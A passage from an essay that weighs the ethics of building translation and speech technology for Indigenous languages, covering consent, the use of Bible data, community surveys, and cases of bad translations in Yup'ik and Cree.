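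*Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025), from the same research group, deliberately used no religious text. Its Guarani Mbya translator scored 40 on chrF. This score can't be compared with the 32 above, because the translator started from a different model and translated into Portuguese, but it does show that a team can make some progress without scripture. Leaving out the Bible did not end the reliance on missionary linguistics, though, since both studies used a Guarani Mbya dictionary held in the archive of SIL, the Bible-translation organisation.

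### Whose consent?

Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023) did what Mager and colleagues advise against. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* describes how they built speech recognition and synthetic voices for 1,107 languages at Meta, using recordings of people reading the New Testament. They did address the ethics, which Hutchinson found to be rare. The Christian ethicists they consulted concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning.

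They also tested for bias. For each of 51 languages, they listed the words that were at least twice as common in their Bible data as on the web. Two systems, one trained on scripture and the other on readings from Wikipedia, then transcribed the same recordings. The scripture-trained system produced the listed words more often, but only by 0.7 percentage points. Pratap and colleagues acknowledge that the lists were rough. The English one included "you" and "that". They used an automatic method because they could not find speakers of most of the languages.

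The low figure is believable for speech recognition, where the recording largely determines what the system should write. A translation system has more freedom to fill gaps with familiar phrases, so the result is weak evidence about machine translation.

It doesn't address consent. Christian ethicists can tell a company whether it will offend Christians, but they can't speak for a people whose language missionaries wrote down in order to convert them. Even if the company's system had no measurable bias, the company would still have used that people's language without asking. Consent is also a question for the readers. Most of the recordings have a single speaker, so the synthetic voice for a language presumably resembles that of one person, who agreed to read scripture aloud and may never have imagined this use.

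A speech recognition team that follows the rule against using the Bible gives up something that people might want. Pratap and colleagues' system made fewer than half as many word errors as Whisper, a leading speech recogniser of the time, across 54 languages. Scripture alone can evidently produce a useful speech recogniser, whereas in Domingues and colleagues' experiment it produced a nearly useless translator. A machine translation team therefore loses little by following Mager and colleagues' advice where the Bible is the only text. Where other texts exist, somebody is probably already in touch with speakers who could be asked.

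Some Indigenous communities might very much want a team to use Bible translations. Hutchinson notes that some have used these translations to maintain their languages, and that the Anindilyakwa of northern Australia reinterpreted the missions' Christianity in their own way. A team that drops the Bible without asking also makes a decision for other people, though that decision is easier to reverse than using it without asking.

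Recent practice has changed little. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) is a collection of scripture recordings and synthetic voices for low-resource languages. Its makers checked, for every language, that the recordings had a Creative Commons licence allowing reuse. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that religious text can be culturally sensitive and promise not to imply that faith communities endorse the work. The statement does not mention the consent of the people who speak the languages, though the makers could have recorded this in the same language-by-language check.

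## Do other researchers and Indigenous organisations agree?

Researchers who cite Mager and colleagues mostly do so to support the general point that people who build language software should work with the people who speak the language. *It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024) cites the study in passing, alongside Liu and colleagues' paper, for the opinions that communities have expressed about data governance. This slightly overstates whom the study represents, since Mager and colleagues said that their 22 participants spoke only for themselves. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) lists the study among four papers that "reached the same conclusion" about putting engagement with communities first.

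Those four papers are not independent. Mager and colleagues cite Bird's 2020 paper, which is one of the four, and draw on Schwartz, as do Cooper and colleagues. Agreement among people who have read the same few papers is weaker evidence than it looks. Cooper and colleagues finished their interviews in June 2023, a month before Mager and colleagues' paper appeared in the proceedings, so the interviews are better evidence.

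### Advice from people who run such projects

Cooper and colleagues held hour-long interviews with 17 researchers who work on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. All 17 insisted that a project "must start with a community need", and that outsiders learn to recognise such needs through long relationships. Many warned against starting with a technology. They preferred to show people existing tools and let them experiment with their own languages. Several wanted the data stored in an archive that the community could still open years later, because "apps and websites are disposable".

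By this standard, Mager and colleagues were wrong to start with MT. Their questionnaire asked about MT but not whether participants would rather have a dictionary, a speech recogniser or another teacher, so people who welcomed MT might still have ranked it last.

Mager and colleagues' participants belong to the communities concerned, so they can say what they want, though most wrote only a line or two. Cooper and colleagues' interviewees know from experience how projects go wrong, but most are not Indigenous, and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community. Cooper and colleagues admit that this gives them "limited insight" into what the communities think. The Australian interviews are therefore mostly second-hand evidence of what communities want from technology. Both groups recommend working with speakers, which strengthens that advice.

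Cooper and colleagues also want reviewers of NLP papers on Indigenous languages to judge how the researchers engaged with the community. Mager and colleagues' recommendations are voluntary and include no such review. Under Cooper and colleagues' proposal, a team that downloaded its sentence pairs and never met a speaker would have to explain why to get published.

### Is machine translation the right tool?

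Bird doubts that most small languages need MT. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Bird divides the world's 7,000 or so languages into about 500 institutional languages, which have standard spelling and a place in schools, and about 6,500 oral vernaculars, which people speak locally and seldom write. Vernacular speakers ask an elder when they want to know something in their language, instead of looking it up, and they use a contact language with outsiders. As in 2020, Bird concludes that developers should work on contact languages, and argues that vernaculars need something other than speech recognition and MT.

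Bird also expects MT to work poorly for vernaculars even where somebody wants it. Companies would deliver text to people who do not read their own language. Many local concepts have no counterpart elsewhere, so a translator has to explain them, and a system can't learn to do that from sentences paired with their translations. Bird describes an African scholar who thought a translation app would let a friend in Switzerland learn about ancestral food from her grandmother in Nigeria. Bird asked which of the twenty or more dialects of Yoruba the app would use, and what it would do with ingredients that have no name in English. The friend already mixed some Yoruba into her English and wanted to learn more, so Bird would build software to help her do that.

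Even in an emergency, Bird (2022) would leave the last step to people. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* suggests using MT to translate a tsunami warning from one standardised language to another, after which bilingual speakers can pass it on. These speakers can also fix messages that would make no sense locally even if translated accurately. For example, Aboriginal people in overcrowded houses were told to "stand apart from each other", when "stay in your family groups" would have suited them better.

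In the same paper, Bird criticises a 2018 paper by Manuel Mager and others, which listed missing spelling norms and large dialect differences among the difficulties for language technology. Bird calls the impulse to standardise writing for the sake of software "scriptism", meaning the belief that writing is a better form of language than speech. Bird sees variation as the natural state of a language, and as a problem only for those who want to scale up their technology. Bird's 2024 essay gives an example from Arnhem Land in northern Australia of the harm standardisation can do. After Kunwinjku acquired a standard spelling, its speakers knew that there was a correct way to write and that they had not learned it, so writing anything down risked embarrassment. By 2023, Mager and colleagues were naming standardisation as a cause of language endangerment.

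Mager and colleagues published before Bird's 2024 essay, but their paper contains several possible replies to it. The best is that some participants wanted MT for talking to people who speak only the Indigenous language, and for hospitals and government offices. A contact language doesn't help a patient who doesn't speak it. Bird would presumably suggest that a bilingual relative interpret, but there may not be one at the hospital, and the patient may not want a relative to hear. Still, few participants had this kind of translation in mind. More wanted help with learning or teaching, which fits Bird's view at least as well.

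The other replies are weaker. One is that Mexico and Bolivia have a legal duty to translate official documents, but they could fulfil it with translations that nobody reads. Mager and colleagues also point out that Wixarika and Quechua speakers write to each other on apps such as WhatsApp and post memes on Facebook. This is good evidence that these languages aren't purely oral, but two people chatting in Quechua don't need a translator. Mager and colleagues say their findings also apply to speech translation for languages without a written tradition. Speech translation would avoid the literacy problem, but some concepts would still need explaining.

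Bird accepts that some communities develop a local language for schools and literature, and that this need not damage its local uses. The dispute is therefore narrower than it first appears, and what matters is who chooses. Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, argue that Indigenous people should be able to use whichever of their language varieties they prefer. Most Indigenous people in Australia speak Aboriginal English, and for many it expresses who they are, so a contact language can be more than a way to communicate with outsiders. Cooper and colleagues' interviewees also stressed contact languages, but the two papers share two authors, Ned Cooper and Ben Hutchinson, so they are not fully independent support.

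Bird's approach to consent hardly differs from that of Mager and colleagues. In Kabulwarnamyo, an Arnhem Land settlement of about 50 people, Bird recorded eight residents giving guided tours of the same 18 places, to help newcomers learn the local language. A senior elder approved the route, the guides were paid, and Bird keeps the recordings for use only in that community. Bird reached these terms by living with the residents. Bird does not discuss Mager and colleagues' survey.

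### Demand in Indonesia

Al Kautsar and colleagues offer a much larger sample of speakers. They put a questionnaire online for two months in late 2024 and got 861 responses. After removing people who failed simple attention checks, they had 811, covering 70 of Indonesia's more than 700 regional languages and 35 of its 38 provinces. Respondents rated six technologies, and Al Kautsar and colleagues turned the ratings into a score from 0 to 1:

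$$\text{score} = \frac{3N_{\text{very important}} + 2N_{\text{important}} + N_{\text{not very important}}}{3N}$$

Each labelled $N$ is the number of people who gave that rating, and the plain $N$ is the total. Information retrieval (search) came first with 0.860, MT came second with 0.771, and digital assistants came last with 0.664.

The score for MT is less impressive than it looks, because Al Kautsar and colleagues calculated it differently from the others. Respondents could tick any number of five reasons why MT might matter, or say that it was not important. One or two ticks counted as "important" and three or more as "very important", while no answer counted as "not very important". If every respondent had ticked only one reason, MT would have scored 0.667, still higher than digital assistants. The survey shows that many people see a use for MT, but it can't establish that they want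 it more than, for example, speech recognition.

Respondents most often wanted to translate from their regional language into Indonesian, followed by the reverse. If speakers could just switch to the contact language, as Bird suggests, there should be little demand for translation in either direction. Perhaps they want people from other regions to understand them without having to switch languages themselves.

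Of the respondents, 363 believed that current AI has privacy problems, and 44.9% of them said they were concerned about AI. Among the 197 who saw no such problems, 26.9% were concerned. Al Kautsar and colleagues connect this with caution about sharing personal information, such as health problems, which is a separate issue from a people's control over its language.

These respondents also differ from Mager and colleagues' participants. About 70% speak a language that Al Kautsar and colleagues class as stable, and more than 80% had been to university. Al Kautsar and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, so they too probably reached people who are comfortable with technology. Only 17 respondents spoke a moribund language (one close to disappearing), and their score for MT was about a fifth below the average. That group is too small to support a firm conclusion, but the result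 is a reason not to assume that the smallest communities want the same things as larger ones.

### When nobody checks with speakers

After Typhoon Merbok hit western Alaska in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a Californian company, Accent on Languages, to translate information about disaster aid into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. KYUK, the local public radio station, reported in *Lost in translation* (2023) that speakers could not understand the translations. In one Yup'ik document, "State News Desk" became a sentence about a dog and a curtain. An Iñupiaq brochure used the script of Canada's Inuktitut, but Inuktitut speakers could not understand it either.

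The linguist Gary Holton traced the Yup'ik phrases to a book of stories and interviews that Ekaterina Rubtsova collected in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. He told Thiessen (2023) that somebody had put words from the book in random order. Thiessen's Associated Press report, *'Your husband is a polar bear, skinny'*, is named after one of the sentences. The company's chief executive would not tell reporters how this had happened. High Country News called the work "potentially fraudulent". None of these reports found that the company had used AI.

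In a June 2026 document, the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia that helps First Nations revive their languages, described the Alaskan text as "believed to be AI-translated", but the KYUK report it cites does not mention AI. Reporters did establish that the text contained copied phrases, and that FEMA sent some of it to local radio stations and newspapers even though one of its spokespeople had thought it looked strange.

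FEMA said that nobody lost aid because of the errors. KYUK reported in *FEMA under civil rights investigation after 'unintelligible' disaster relief application information* (2023) that the episode still led to a federal civil rights investigation. According to a later article in High Country News, FEMA now uses only Alaska-based vendors for Alaska Native languages and requires a second quality check of every translation. Mager and colleagues would approve of both rules, but FEMA adopted them after a scandal, and nothing suggests that it had read their paper.

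AI did become an issue after the next big storm, Typhoon Halong, in October 2025. Prisma International, a company that combines AI with human translators, advertised for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq speakers, and FEMA would not say whether it planned to hire the company. Annie Rosenthal reported in KYUK's *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages* (2025) that Prisma seems always to use human translators alongside its software. That would help with accuracy, but it doesn't settle who owns the translators' work. Crystal Hill-Pennington, who teaches Native law in Fairbanks, worried that outside companies could train AI on Indigenous translators' work and profit from it without involving the community again.

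The Standing Rock Sioux had already gone through a similar experience that did not involve AI. Lakota elders spent years sharing their knowledge with a nonprofit that had promised to help preserve the language. The nonprofit then copyrighted the material and tried to sell it back to the tribe's members in textbooks. In 2022 the tribal council voted to banish the organisation. The elders had taken part throughout, but without an agreement on ownership, their participation did not protect them.

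The second well-known case concerns books for learners. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* reports that Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor, found that most of the words in sample pages from *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives* were mistranslated or invented. The book translated *nikan*, which means "in the front", as "all". Plains Cree does not have adjectives in the full sense. APTN could find no trace of the supposed author, Thomas Bear. Antti Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, called the series "entirely fraudulent and gibberish" in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (2024).

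The book's false content is well established, but it is only likely that AI wrote it. Three AI detectors rated the introduction as entirely machine-written, but such detectors make mistakes. Amazon removed the Cree book after APTN contacted the company, while a similar Ojibwe series disappeared and then returned under new listings. In Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, a language coordinator feared that new learners would trust the Ojibwe book and feel hurt and discouraged when they tried to use what they had learned.

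Neither case proves that an MT system caused harm, but both show how easily nonsense in a small language goes unnoticed by those who can't read it, including a federal agency and the world's largest bookseller. MT would make such text easier to produce, which is a good reason to have speakers check it.

### What the organisations ask for

The First Peoples' Cultural Council wrote its advice, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026), with the US nonprofit Endangered Languages Project and Aidan Pine of Canada's National Research Council. It does not cite Mager and colleagues, so any agreement between the two probably owes little to the 2023 paper. Like Mager and colleagues, Pine and the two organisations want consent before work starts, but they also want companies to seek it again before releasing anything.

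Pine and the organisations are much firmer about ownership than Mager and colleagues' participants, who were divided. They say that community collaborators must own the data and models entirely, and that nobody should release either as open source without clear consent from a community language authority. They advise communities not to rush into partnerships, to block automated copying of material they put online, and to consider closing some of it to the public. One of their ten questions for technology companies is how the company checks that the speakers it works with have authority to share what belongs to their community. Mager and colleagues recognised that speakers might lack this authority but did not suggest a way to check.

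Their main example is Meta's speech project, which trained synthetic voices on New Testament recordings. They say Meta built voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada, apparently against the recording publisher's terms, and released them without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it used. They also report that communities fear hearing software imitate relatives who have died, and an accurate system would make that worse.

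The document is limited because its writers, who describe themselves as practitioners, engineers and researchers, did not survey communities. They argue that overselling AI draws money away from slower community-led work, which is similar to Bird's complaint that nobody tests whether technology helps a language survive.

UNESCO approaches ownership differently. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), UNESCO published conclusions on 21 October from a meeting in New York it organised with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre. The conclusions centre on data commons, arrangements through which a community sets the terms for accessing and using its language data. They also call for Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the earliest stages of design. This goes further than asking for participation and comes closer to data sovereignty, a people's right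 to control the data, knowledge and cultural expressions it creates.

A data commons would also have been a useful extra option in Mager and colleagues' question about ownership. With a commons, a community could open its everyday sentences to everyone, keep its ceremonies closed and charge companies for commercial use. But UNESCO's conclusions are not binding. The accompanying programme, announced in The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, gives six months of training and mentoring to only five or six Indigenous-led projects. Microsoft helps to run it, although a commons is supposed to control access by technology companies, among others.

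Manuel Mager's emphasis has broadened since the 2023 paper, which dealt only with translation. On 2 September 2026 Mager, now at the Universidad Iberoamericana, lectured on the "digital survival" of the native languages of the Americas at a seminar of INAH, Mexico's national institute of anthropology and history. According to INAH, Mager still held that digitising a language involves more than collecting data and training algorithms, and that communities must be able to decide how others use their linguistic heritage. In Mager's account, a language survives digitally when people can use current technology to write, teach, document, research and translate it, and to produce knowledge in it, without cutting it off from the communities that give it meaning. Bird could accept most of that list, but would probably object to putting writing first.
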